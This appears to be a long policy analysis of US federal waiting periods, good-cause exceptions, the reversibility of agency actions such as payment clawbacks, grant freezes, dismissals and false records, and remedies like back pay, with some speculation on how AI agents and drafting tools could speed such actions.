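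A ban on layoffs does little to keep staff when an agency's leaders can make them want to leave, and the bureau still shrank. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* (2026) puts its staff at about 1,723 before the cuts and 1,174 when the bureau submitted the revised plan, which would keep 556. In May 2026 the bureau announced that it would move everyone to its Washington headquarters, which Cai describes as likely to drive resignations.

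### A waiting period that helps the president

A waiting period protects, while it runs, whoever prefers the status quo. This is usually the person who will lose a job or benefit when the period ends, but under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 it can be the president.

Under the Impoundment Control Act, a president who wants to cancel spending that Congress has required must send Congress a proposal, and may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers it. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the funds. But many appropriations expire on 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. If the president sends the proposal after the middle of August, the money can expire before the 45 days are up, without Congress having voted to cancel it. This is known as a pocket rescission.

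President Trump attempted a pocket rescission of about $4.9 billion in foreign aid in late August 2025. The Government Accountability Office considers the manoeuvre illegal, which the administration disputes. Aid organisations sued. On 26 September, four days before the funds were due to expire, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The Court thought the government would likely succeed in arguing that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from bringing this kind of suit, but it did not finally decide the question.

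The withholding starts at once, and the delay gives it time to become permanent, so a longer period would do more harm. Congress could remove the incentive to withhold money until it expires by keeping the money available for as many extra days as the president had held it back. The same problem could arise with any automated payment system that can pause a payment pending review, if the recipient's entitlement, lease or project has an end date.

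### Steps that need no waiting period

None of the periods in the table applies when an agency cancels a grant to an organisation. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to grants, benefits, contracts and agency personnel from its ordinary rulemaking requirements, so an agency may also be able to change its general policy on grants without the 30-day delay. A grant's own terms may promise notice, but at the NEH, DOGE claimed "exceptional circumstances" in the termination letter to justify not giving it.

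In most cases, people can challenge a change to data only after it is made. If an official or an AI agent wrongly alters someone's record, the Privacy Act lets that person request a correction. The agency has ten working days to acknowledge the request and must then "promptly" correct the record or explain why it won't. If it refuses, the person can ask for an internal review, which should take no more than 30 working days, and can then sue. But the person must first notice the change, and by then the agency may have passed the altered record on to others.

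Before an agency adds a new purpose for routinely disclosing records to outsiders, the Privacy Act requires it to publish the new use and allow 30 days for comment. The Act requires no such notice when the agency's own officers and employees need the records for their work. A newly appointed employee with a login can therefore start searching a database on the first day, and so can an AI agent working through that employee's account, provided the agency accepts that the work requires it.

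An agency's leaders can start with the steps that require no waiting period. At the CFPB, they issued a stop-work order on 10 February 2025, more than two months before the layoff notices of 17 April. If Judge Jackson had not intervened, staff with 60 days' notice could have spent the whole notice period locked out of a bureau that had already stopped working.

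## Good-cause and emergency exceptions

Most waiting periods in federal law have an exception for urgent cases, and the agency that wants to act is usually the first to decide whether its case is urgent. The broadest exception is in the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency that finds "good cause" can issue a rule without first asking for public comment and put it into effect without the usual 30-day wait. It can also use good cause to skip the 60-day delay for major rules.

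The good-cause exception covers rules, so an agency can't use it to dismiss an employee or stop one person's benefit. But courts have spent decades deciding which claims of urgency to accept, and an exception to any new waiting period for automated action would raise the same problem.

### The two tests

To skip public comment, an agency must find that seeking comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and publish that finding in the rule with brief reasons. Courts generally accept "unnecessary" only for minor technical changes or when the agency has no choice about what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). They rarely distinguish between the other two grounds and mostly ask whether waiting would do real harm.

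One appeals court upheld emergency safety rules issued after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months. The Supreme Court upheld an emergency COVID-19 rule even though the health department had spent two months preparing it. But courts have rejected emergency claims from agencies that had waited six to eight months, and they expect evidence of a specific harm that delay would cause.

Sometimes announcing a rule in advance would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts let the government impose price controls without warning, because sellers who knew of a coming freeze would have rushed to raise prices. A later court refused to extend this reasoning to pipeline construction. Companies can change a price overnight, but they plan construction projects long in advance, and the agency had no evidence that they could speed them up.

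The test for skipping the 30-day delay is separate from the test for skipping public comment and, in some courts, easier to meet. The agency has to weigh the need for immediate action against fairness to people who need time to prepare. One court found good cause to skip the delay but not public comment on the same rule. Agencies often give one justification for both, and courts often don't distinguish between the two tests.

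Courts review an agency's finding of good cause only if somebody sues, and they have disagreed about how much to defer to it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Courts will therefore probably decide independently what "good cause" means but give agencies more leeway on the facts.

Courts usually cancel a rule if the agency wrongly skipped comment. The penalty can be slight if the agency wrongly skipped only the 30-day delay. Two courts gave the rule no effect for 30 days and let it stand after that. An agency can also issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, then invite comments and perhaps replace it with a final version. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that these late comments were sufficient for the replacement. Once the replacement is in force, a court may dismiss a challenge to the interim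 rule as moot.

### How often agencies use it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked at 568 major rules and about 30,000 others from 2003 to 2010. Agencies had published no proposal for about 35% of the major rules and 44% of the rest (GAO, 2012). Among the rules without a proposal, agencies cited good cause for roughly 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others, or about 27% of all rules in each group.

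GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the newest count, covers the 1,177 major rules that agencies issued from January 2013 to January 2025. Of these, 116 were interim final rules with no prior proposal, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Those 82 are only 7% of major rules, but GAO left out ordinary final rules that skipped comment, so the figure doesn't show a decline from 27%. Half of the 82 responded to COVID-19. Agencies asked for comments afterwards on all but one of the 116 interim rules, but never followed 64 of them with a final rule.

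GAO's count ends on the day Trump returned to office. *Access Denied* (2025), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group opposed to the administration's approach, covers the period from then to the end of July 2025. It found that six agencies issued 182 of 591 rules, or 31%, without public participation. That is slightly below GAO's shares for 2003 to 2010. The samples differ too much for a close comparison, but they show no sign of a surge in the first six months. Agencies' reasons for skipping public participation changed more than how often they skipped it.

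### The memorandum of April 2025 and the courts

In his *Memorandum on Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* of 9 April, Trump (2025) told agencies to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. He argued that enforcing an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary where a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. Agencies had to attach a brief statement of good cause to each repeal and send the White House's regulatory office a one-page explanation for each suspect regulation they decided to keep.

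The weak point in this argument is who decides that a regulation is unlawful. If a court has already struck down the whole regulation, there may be nothing left to discuss. But when an agency alone concludes that a regulation is unlawful, the public may well disagree, and an appeals court held in 1982 that the question deserves notice and comment. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026), a critical study from Harvard's environmental law programme, found that few agencies had used the memorandum's theory. It found none that had claimed good cause based on a new reading of a statute backed by *Loper Bright*, the first case on Trump's list.

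Agencies have more often tried other routes. The Energy Department repealed a limit on shower-head water flow six days after Trump ordered it to, citing only his order. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all shower heads already met the old limit. When agencies gave the same reason for freezing wind-energy approvals, a Massachusetts court ruled in December 2025 that a presidential order was not a sufficient explanation.

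An agency can gain from an interim rule without ever having to prove good cause. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used interim rules to postpone deadlines for steelmakers to cut toxic emissions and for oil and gas producers to cut methane. Environmental groups challenged both rules. The EPA replaced them with final rules on 3 December, after 153 days for steel and 125 for methane, and the court dismissed the methane case as moot. The steel case lasted until 17 July 2026, 379 days after the EPA published the interim rule, when the court held that it could offer "no meaningful relief" even if the EPA had lacked good cause. The challengers can still attack the final rules, but the companies have already had the extra time.

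The Justice Department did worse with a rule on deportation appeals, which it published on 6 February 2026 without prior comment on the grounds that it concerned internal procedure and foreign affairs. The rule would have cut the time to appeal from 30 days to 10 and made dismissal the normal outcome. Judge Randolph Moss cancelled its main provisions in March, hours before it was due to take effect. He wrote that such issues should be "considered and addressed before—rather than after—a rule takes effect", as Townhall's *Federal Judge Puts Another Snag in Trump Admin's Deportation Efforts* (2026) reports. The government has appealed. The 31 days between publication and the effective date gave the court just enough time to rule. If the rule had taken effect immediately, it would have been in force for a month before the same judgment.

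Other rulings have gone both ways. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge struck down a $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas, partly for lack of comment, although another court had upheld the fee (The Regulatory Review, *Week in Review*, 2026). In November a Maryland judge paused a ban on new brokers selling health plans under the Affordable Care Act because the health department had probably needed to ask for comments first (Foretek, *Judge Pauses Ban On New ACA Insurance Brokers*, 2026). The government won later that month when a judge let the Labor Department finalise a six-year-old proposal without a fresh comment period (Brill, *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union Disclosure Rule Challenge*, 2026). Courts have held the previous administration to the same requirements. An appeals court voided a Biden-era efficiency standard for stoves because the Energy Department had used a fast procedure meant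 for uncontroversial rules (KSL, *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*).

The Act also exempts rules on benefits and grants from public comment. The health department had voluntarily taken comments on these rules since 1971, but it ended that policy in March 2025, calling the extra steps costly and inflexible.

### Shorter notice for layoffs

The exception for layoffs is much tighter. Under the reduction-in-force section of the U.S. Code, the president can shorten the 60-day notice period for a particular layoff if circumstances that were "not reasonably foreseeable" make it necessary. The agency head must request the change, give reasons, and say how many days to cut. The notice period cannot fall below 30 days.

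The CFPB did not use this power to shorten notice for its April 2025 layoffs, since its notices ran for the full 60 days. Even if it had obtained the shortest notice allowed, 30 days, Judge Jackson's ruling the next day would have come 29 days before anyone lost a job. A new waiting period could copy this minimum. The good-cause exception has no minimum, so an agency that successfully claims good cause can eliminate the delay for a rule.

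### What AI could change

None of these rulings depended on whether AI had drafted a rule or a finding of urgency, and GAO's figures don't show how agencies drafted theirs. DOGE's claim of "exceptional circumstances" at the NEH was a standard phrase in a form letter, and an agency can already repeat such a claim a thousand times without AI. The discussion of AI below is therefore speculation, based on how courts have treated older claims.

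A copied claim is easy to attack because it lacks the specific facts that courts ask for. A language model could search an agency's files and write a different finding for each of 200 repeals, citing particular accidents, costs or deadlines. Some of the citations might be wrong or irrelevant, but challengers would have to check them one by one, and judges tend to defer to agencies on facts. This would raise T, the time before a court order in the earlier formula. The steel case took nearly a year with only one finding to examine.

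AI could also weaken agencies' arguments for good cause. In 1984 a court accepted good cause partly because three employees had to write several complicated rules by a deadline set by Congress. An agency with software that can draft proposals and sort comments would find it harder to argue that it lacked the staff. Sorting comments quickly would remove a real obstacle, since one interim rule in GAO's review drew over 120,000 of them.

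Agencies may also start to cite fast automated threats. If automated fraud were draining a benefit programme by the minute, an agency with evidence of the attack would have a strong case for acting at once, without a comment period. It would have a weaker case for keeping the same measures in place six months later. If agencies can foresee such attacks, they can take comments now on how they will respond. Courts already reject claims of emergency when the agency's own delay made the situation worse.

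The reasoning about price controls could also apply to more activities. If companies or fraudsters use AI to react to a proposal within hours, more of what they do will resemble changing a price, which is quick, rather than building a pipeline, which is slow. The government would still have to show that people could react that quickly and probably would.

### Narrowing the exception for automated action

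The government has good reasons to want broad wording. Congress can't list every emergency in advance, and a definition that suits air safety may not suit bank failures or epidemics. In 1946 Congress considered limiting the exception to "unavoidable lack of time or other emergency" and decided against it. Speed can also help the people a delay is meant to protect. In 2021 agencies issued rules against surprise medical bills without taking prior comment, partly because patients might otherwise put off treatment for fear of the cost. Schneider (2021) thinks amending the exception is unrealistic and undesirable, and would rather have courts police it better.

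One modest change would keep the existing grounds for an exception but require a named official to sign each finding. If reading a finding and checking its evidence takes half an hour, one person can sign about 16 in a working day, however many the software produces. But the signature requirement slows the process only if the official actually reads the finding and checks the evidence. McDonald let the NEH's letters go out under his name without knowing that ChatGPT had written DOGE's explanations. The official should also have to state which facts make the action urgent and how he or she checked them.

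Automatic expiry would stop temporary measures from becoming permanent by neglect. The Regulatory Accountability Act, a bill in the Congress before last, would have ended an interim rule after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary process. That might have affected some of the 64 interim rules that, by GAO's count, agencies never finalised. It would not have affected the EPA's postponements, which the agency replaced in 125 and 153 days. For most people whose payments are stopped, 180 days is far too long, and expiry would need to restart the payments automatically.

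Prompt outside review deals more directly with cases like the EPA's. A statute could let the agency act at once but end its permission after, say, 14 days unless a court or independent board had confirmed the emergency. Delay in court would then count against the agency. Reviewers could probably handle major rules, since GAO found that, outside the pandemic, only two to ten a year were issued without a prior proposal. They couldn't examine 100,000 stopped payments in two weeks, so they would have to review the claim of urgency once for the whole campaign.

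The last option is to let only the reversible part of an action go ahead early. During a fraud attack, an agency could hold suspicious payments but would have to wait before closing accounts, reporting debts or spending the money on something else. This would fit most emergencies, because an agency can usually stop the immediate loss without making the stop permanent. An interim final rule seems to be an existing version of this. Seidenfeld (2023) argues that it can reconcile speed with public comment, though the final rule may be worse than one that began with a proposal. But a rule that is legally interim can still have effects that can't be reversed. For example, if an oil company delayed repairs during the EPA's 125 days, the methane that leaked is still in the air.

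## Which government actions can be undone

If an agency may carry out only the reversible part of an action in an emergency, it has to know which part that is. To classify it, it helps to ask whether anyone recorded the earlier state, who has the power to restore it, and what has happened in the meantime to the people affected and to anyone who dealt with them.

The questions adapt the conditions for undoing AI agents' actions set by Waghmare and Sufi, who rate each action from the standpoint of a "principal", the person or system that would undo it using its existing powers. In software, the principal is often the user who made the mistake and wants to fix it, but in government it is usually the agency that acted, which may not want to reverse its action. An action that is technically easy to reverse can therefore last for years.

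### Payments

An agency that withholds a payment keeps the money and can still pay it until the appropriation expires. On 30 September 2025, the last day of the fiscal year, Judge Mary McElroy barred the Trump administration from permanently diverting $233 million in disaster funds from 12 states. *Judge orders Trump admin to preserve $233M in FEMA grants* (Cheney, 2025) reports that her order came only hours before the states would have lost the money for good.

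When the government sends money by mistake, how long it has to get the money back depends on the payment system. The Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries federal wages, benefits and grants, gathers transfers into batches and settles them on a schedule. Fedwire, a separate system run by the Federal Reserve, settles each payment immediately. *NOTC Legal Memo No 1* (Notes on the Crises, 2025) explains that an ACH payment can be reversed after settlement, but only in narrow circumstances.

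Nacha, the association that governs the ACH payment network, requires a reversal to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. The sender must also have made one of a few specified errors, such as paying twice or paying the wrong account. Failing to fund the payment doesn't count. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) adds that the recipient's bank doesn't have to process a reversal and may return it if the account is short of money, so even a prompt reversal may fail if the recipient has already spent the payment.

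*Federal Government Participation in the Automated Clearing House* (1999), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets agencies reverse "duplicate or erroneous" payments within the same time limits. The agency must certify to the Treasury's payments bureau that the reversal complies with the law on recovering the money. The regulation doesn't require the agency to warn the recipient or get outside approval.

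On 4 February 2025, New York City received $80.5 million from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to reimburse it for sheltering migrants released from federal custody. FEMA had approved the payment, but on 11 February the government took all of it back by ACH reversal. According to the newsletter Programmable Mutter, that was the fifth business day, the last on which a reversal was possible. The city's comptroller had at first thought that the money came by Fedwire, which would have made the payment irreversible.

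FEMA's letter accusing the city of noncompliance is dated 18 February, a week after the reversal. The city sued on 21 February, arguing among other things that the government had broken the ACH rules. In early March Judge Jennifer Rearden refused to order the money's immediate return. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The City of New York v. Trump*, she found no irreparable harm because the funds were still "obligated" (legally committed to the city). The city replied that federal grant databases already showed a zero balance. In a separate case, another judge barred FEMA from freezing money under the same programme, but by July 2026 New York had won no relief.

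Rearden's ruling shows a problem with emergency court orders. A plaintiff usually has to show harm that a later judgment can't repair, so a quick order is harder to get when the loss looks easy to reverse. A loss of money looks very easy to reverse, and New York waited more than a year. If a statute exempted "reversible" actions from a waiting period, people in the city's position would get neither advance notice nor a quick hearing, unless the statute also set a deadline for review.

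A waiting period before each reversal wouldn't solve this either. If an agency had to give ten days' notice, the five banking days would usually run out first, and a fraudster could empty the account. It would be better to let the agency briefly hold the disputed money while someone outside the agency checked the claim of error.

### The frozen climate grants

The largest test of such a hold is the dispute over the Environmental Protection Agency's climate grants. In 2022 Congress created the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, and under President Biden the EPA awarded $20 billion of it to eight organisations to finance clean energy projects. Citibank held the money in accounts in the grantees' names. On 8 March 2025 one grantee, Climate United Fund, sued because it couldn't access its account. On 11 March the EPA, now under President Trump, sent notices terminating all the grants, citing possible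 fraud and a mismatch with its priorities.

| Date | Event | Days from termination |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | EPA terminates the grants | 0 |
| 15 April 2025 | Judge Tanya Chutkan blocks the terminations and orders Citibank to release funds | 35 |
| 16 April 2025 | Appeals court suspends the release | 36 |
| 2 September 2025 | Three-judge panel rules for the EPA | 175 |
| 4 August 2026 | Full appeals court rules for the grantees | 511 |
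| 2 November 2026 | EPA and Citibank petition the Supreme Court | 601 |

*Federal court freezes multibillion-dollar Biden climate fund* reports that the order of 16 April told Citibank not to release any funds and required that "no party take any action, directly or indirectly" on the disputed grants. The grantees couldn't spend the money and the EPA couldn't take it back. The appeals court changed its mind about who should win, and the money was still there for both decisions.

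A freeze of this kind protects both sides. If the grantees had lent the money to hundreds of solar projects and then lost the case, the EPA would have struggled to recover it. The grantees might not have got the money back, even after winning, if the EPA had already taken it. In July 2025 Congress repealed the section that created the fund and cancelled its "unobligated balances", meaning money not yet committed to anyone. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* describes how the grantees relied on this wording to argue that Congress had left existing grants alone. If the EPA had completed the terminations in the spring, before the repeal, it could have argued that the money was no longer committed and that Congress had cancelled it.

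Even so, the delay weakened the grantees' position. In the D.C. Circuit's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026), six of ten judges upheld the ban on carrying out the terminations. Chief Judge Srinivasan voted the other way, but wrote that he would have sided with the grantees on this point if Congress had not repealed the section. Judge Millett noted that Congress had also cancelled the money for administering the programme, and thought a court probably couldn't make the EPA pay for that from its other funds. The grants may therefore survive without the office meant to run them.

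The freeze also harms the grantees more than the EPA, which loses little by waiting. Chutkan found that freezing the accounts had halted projects across the country and disrupted approved transactions. Two days after the August ruling, the EPA announced that the grantees had agreed to leave roughly $17 billion untouched during the appeal. *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the grantees could be waiting until summer 2027. *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (Phillis, 2026) reports that, as of 19 November, the Supreme Court had not said whether it would take the case.

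One grantee, the Coalition for Green Capital, had withdrawn some money before the appeals court's stay. In October 2026 the court confirmed that the stay didn't cover those funds, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* If Chutkan's order had been in effect for a week instead of a day, all the grantees might have withdrawn money. To preserve a remedy by freezing money, a court has to act before either side moves it.

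### Jobs and the offices that depend on them

An agency can easily reinstate a dismissed employee on paper, but neither the agency nor a court can make that person leave a new job and come back.

An office loses its capacity faster than it loses its people. Suppose 5% of the dismissed employees who are still available take other jobs each month and will not return. After 115 days, the time the NEH grantees waited for their first ruling, 82% would still be available. After 401 days, when those grantees got their final judgment, about half would be.

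Suppose a team needs eight specialists, each of whom knows something the others don't. If each has a 5% chance of leaving every month, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are still available is about 21% after 115 days and below 1% after 401. The 5% is an assumption, and departures would not really be independent. The people with the most marketable skills would probably leave first, and colleagues often follow one another. An office could recover four-fifths of its staff and still be unable to do its work because it lacks one of these specialists.

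The share of dismissed staff who return is therefore a poor measure of whether a mass dismissal has been undone. A better measure would compare the office's output before and after the dismissal, such as the number of complaints it handles or inspections it completes. Even blocking dismissals before they take effect may not fully preserve an office. The CFPB still shrank after courts stopped its mass layoffs, and employees who leave during a dispute take their knowledge with them. A waiting period therefore preserves more of an office if staff keep working until it ends, which the CFPB's planned lockout would have prevented.

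### Deleted records, false records and disclosures

An agency that deletes a database can restore the records from a complete backup, but doing so may overwrite whatever other people have entered since the backup was made. Suppose a benefits office makes 50,000 legitimate changes a day and restores a copy that is three days old. Unless it has logged those changes separately, it loses 150,000 updates, including new addresses and new claims.

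Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem on a small scale. They let a second writer change a file after a program had edited it, then tried to undo the program's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work. Merging the two versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve any that overlapped. In a similar database test, removing a table that the software had created also erased a row that somebody had added later. These tests used invented files, so they don't measure how often government agencies recover deleted data. But they do show that having a backup only partly solves the problem, and that it helps less each day the database stays in use.

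A false record can be worse than a missing one because it looks valid, so other offices keep acting on it. When a record is missing, a system often stops working and somebody notices.

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration listed living immigrants as dead. A clerk can correct an entry like this in the agency's own database, but the listing can set off several further actions elsewhere. The rules on federal payments show what could happen to a listed person who received a federal benefit by bank transfer:

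1. The paying agency treats the person's authorisation for deposits as ended and stops the payments.
2. It can demand that the bank return the payments made since the recorded date of death. It must make the demand within 120 days of learning of the supposed death, and it can usually reach back six years.
3. If the bank doesn't return what it owes, the government takes the money from the account the bank uses at the Federal Reserve.
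4. The bank may try to recover the loss from its customer's account, if state law or its contract allows.

The bank must immediately send the account owner a copy of the government's notice, which for some people could be the first sign that the government has recorded them as dead. If the bank learns that the customer is alive, it tells the agency, which must try to settle the matter "in a timely manner". If the agency agrees that it made a mistake, it returns the money to the bank. The Code of Federal Regulations sets no fixed deadline for the agency to act or for the bank to repay its customer, and it provides no compensation if the customer couldn't pay rent in the meantime.

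Someone on the list who received no federal benefit would avoid this chain but could face others. Social Security's death records also go to other agencies and to financial firms, and each must receive and apply the correction. A firm that doesn't may refuse the person an account months after Social Security has fixed its own entry.

AI agents could produce false entries faster than people can trace them, and developers publish much more about what agents can do than about how to repair agents' mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* audited 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about AI agents. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one how to challenge it. The audit covered only public documents, so some developers may have better unpublished procedures.

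Disclosure is the simplest case, because nobody can undo it. An agency can ask a recipient to delete a file, or issue a new password or identity number to limit further misuse. But it can't make anyone forget what they have read, and it may never learn who made a copy. If an agency mistakenly gives immigration officers a list of taxpayers' addresses, correcting the mistake the next morning doesn't help a family the officers have already visited.

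### Liens, licences, arrests and detention

Some enforcement actions consist almost entirely of a change to a record. One example is a lien, a creditor's claim on property as security for a debt, which the owner usually has to clear before selling. If the government registers a lien by mistake and removes it a week later, most owners will have lost nothing, but an owner who was due to sell the house that week may have lost the buyer. The same week-long lien is therefore restorable for most owners but at best compensable for one who loses a sale.

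Suspending a driving licence can cause harm on the first day, because a delivery driver who can't drive loses that day's pay. A correction may also fail to reach everyone who needs it. If the licensing office lifts the suspension but the police are still using the previous day's list, an officer may wrongly arrest the driver for driving while suspended.

Review after an arrest comes too late to reverse the harm. A court can order the police to release the person and destroy the arrest record, and the government can pay damages, but neither can undo a night in a cell or make an employer who saw the arrest forget it.

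The harm from detention grows with each day it lasts. A judge who frees someone after three days can't restore those days but can prevent a fourth, so prompt review is still valuable even though the action is irreversible. Review may no longer be enough to end the harm if the government moves the detainee to another country, because a judge may then need a foreign government's help to bring the person back.

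Automation speeds up some of these actions more than others. Software can register 10,000 liens or suspend 10,000 licences overnight, but officers still have to make each arrest, so the number of officers limits the pace of arrests even if an AI system picks every target in seconds. Any gap in review that automation causes is therefore likely to appear first in record changes, which look less serious individually.

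### How reversibility decays

The same action can be restorable on Monday and irreversible by Friday, depending on who it affects and what they had planned for the week. The loss that nobody can repair by restoring the earlier state, after t days, is roughly

a + b × t + the cost of each deadline already missed,

where a is the loss on the first day and b is the loss on each day after that.

In an invented example, an agency wrongly stops a woman's benefit. She borrows to buy food, which costs her $8 a day in interest and fees, and on day 45 she is evicted, which costs her another $4,000. If the agency pays everything it owes her on day 30, she is still $240 worse off. If it pays on day 60, she is $4,480 worse off. The agency restores the benefit in full both times, so its payment records alone wouldn't show the jump in her losses on day 45.

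Each part of the formula needs a different remedy. When most of the harm comes at once, as in a disclosure or an arrest, only a check beforehand can prevent it. When the harm grows daily, a hearing should be quick, even if it is imperfect. When the harm comes from a deadline passing, a court or legislature can extend the deadline or freeze the money so it stays available. The freeze on the climate grants preserved the money, but the projects still stood idle each day.

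A workable approach is for a statute to set a default for each kind of action and let people report a lease, an operation or a house sale that makes their case urgent. Fixed lists of "reversible" and "irreversible" actions would often be wrong about individuals, and examining everyone's circumstances in advance would be slow and, for a campaign against 100,000 people, probably impossible. The defaults below assume that the agency has kept a full record of the situation before the action and is willing, or has been ordered, to restore it.

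| Action | Time for full restoration | Harm that remains afterwards | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a payment | Until the recipient misses a bill or the appropriation expires | Debt, eviction or loss of the money itself | Notice before stopping, and extra time before the money expires |
| Sending an ACH payment in error | Five banking days, if the money is still there | A debt the government may never collect | Checks on a small batch before the rest |
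| Clawing back a payment | Until the recipient has to borrow or cut services | Borrowing costs and lost services | A short hold on the money, with outside review |
| Freezing a grant | Until a project stalls or the law changes | Idle projects and lost partners | A freeze binding both sides, with a deadline for the ruling |
| Dismissing staff | Until they stop work or accept other jobs | Lost knowledge and capacity | A waiting period during which staff keep working |
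| Deleting records | While a complete backup exists and nobody has added new data | Lost or conflicting updates | A tested backup and a delay before permanent erasure |
| Entering a false record | Until another organisation acts on it | Stopped payments and uncorrected copies | A delay before sharing, and a log of every recipient |
| Disclosing data | None | Permanent loss of secrecy | Approval beforehand |
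| Registering a lien | Until a sale or loan falls through | A lost buyer or costlier credit | Notice before registration |
| Suspending a licence | Until the holder loses work or a journey | Lost income and possible arrest | Notice, and same-day correction of police records |
| Arresting someone | None | Lost liberty and reputation | Human approval of each arrest beforehand |
| Detaining someone | None, though release prevents further harm | Every day already spent in detention | A prompt hearing, repeated at short intervals |

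## Reinstatement, back pay and restitution after a wrongful action

Much of the harm that remains after an agency reverses its action is financial, and a government can pay for it later. If it reliably paid for every loss it wrongly caused, there would be less reason to delay its actions. Repayment can mean restitution (a refund of what the government took or withheld) or compensation for the consequences, such as interest on a loan, a lost home or months of distress. An agency can usually work out a refund from its own records, but it has to ask each person about the other losses.

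### What each remedy pays

| Remedy | Who can order it | What the claimant must show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | The Merit Systems Protection Board, an arbitrator or sometimes a court | An unlawful dismissal that this body has the power to review | The time lost, and any job that no longer exists |
| Back pay | The same bodies, or the agency itself | An unjustified action that reduced the employee's pay | Distress, debts and damage to a career |
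| Payment under a grant, contract or statute | The Court of Federal Claims | A contract or law that obliges the government to pay | Usually, any order to restart the programme |
| Refund of a false debt | The agency, a tribunal or a court | That the person did not owe the money | The effects of having had to pay it |
| Damages | A court, or the parties in a settlement | A legal wrong and the loss it caused | People who miss the deadline or can't prove their loss |

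Dismissed federal employees recover most of their money under the Back Pay Act (U.S. Code, *Back pay due to unjustified personnel action*). Someone with authority must first find that the dismissal was unjustified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), that finding can be based on a procedural defect. The employee then receives the pay she would normally have earned, minus any earnings from another job, plus interest compounded daily and reasonable lawyers' fees. She also gets her leave back, and her time away counts as federal service. The Act covers at most the six years before she filed her appeal.

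Suppose an agency wrongly dismisses a woman who earns $80,000 a year, and she gets her job back after 18 months. She would have earned $120,000 in that time. If she spent the last 12 months in a job paying $60,000 a year, the agency owes her $60,000 plus interest and fees. If she sold her house at a loss in the fourth month, the Act does not cover that loss. OPM's *Back Pay* describes the aim as making the employee "financially whole (to the extent possible)".

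Deducting other earnings from back pay is fair to taxpayers, but it weakens the Act as a deterrent, because an agency owes the least to people who find new work quickly. These are often the employees it most needs to keep.

Back pay can also make it harder to stop a dismissal in time. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a probationary employee's lost income and damaged reputation fell short of the irreparable injury she needed to show for a temporary injunction. Judge Rearden reasoned similarly about New York City's $80.5 million.

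People who want money from a grant or contract usually have to sue in a different court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets ordinary federal courts hear suits against the government that seek "relief other than money damages". Most larger money claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, where the claimant has six years to sue. That court can award money the government owes, but it generally can't order an agency to resume funding a project.

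In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that disputes over cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The second ruling, in August, left challenges to the policies behind the cancellations with the ordinary courts. A grantee may therefore have to win one case to show that a policy is unlawful and another to be paid. The grantee may not be able to pursue both at once, because a statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the claimant already has a suit pending elsewhere over substantially the same facts. The NEH grantees won their case before McMahon but did not get an order for immediate payment. The D.C. Circuit's decision for the climate grantees in August 2026 suggests that the division of cases between the Court of Federal Claims and the ordinary courts is still changing.

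### The employees' appeals board

Most dismissed federal employees who want reinstatement or back pay must start at the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). An administrative judge in a regional office decides first, and either side can then ask the board's presidentially appointed members to review the decision. The board has three seats and needs two members for a quorum.

The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of 3,800 cases, which it cleared only in autumn 2024, according to Government Executive (2025). A few months later President Trump fired one member, Cathy Harris, and another, Raymond Limon, retired, leaving one member, too few for a quorum. Dismissed employees kept filing appeals, and the board had received 11,166 by 24 May 2025, more than its regional offices decided in the whole fiscal year to September.

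A second member, James Woodruff, joined in October 2025 and restored the quorum, but with only two members the board loses it whenever one steps aside from a case. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) found that this happened in about 40% of the cases in which workers appealed an administrative judge's decision. The judge's decision then stands without review by the members.

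MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) gives the results in the regional offices:

| Type of appeal | Decided | Dismissed | Settled | Decided on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of probationary employees | 3,535 | 3,498 | 37 | 0 |
| Reduction in force | 72 | 59 | 11 | 2 |
| Other adverse actions | 2,480 | 1,690 | 425 | 365 |
| All appeals, including retirement cases | 9,048 | 7,632 | 702 | 714 |

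Employees withdrew some of the dismissed appeals and filed others too late, so not every dismissal was a good case that the board turned away. But probationary employees brought 39% of the appeals, and no judge decided whether any of their firings was justified. Judges decided 714 appeals of all kinds on the merits and reversed the agency in 89 of them.

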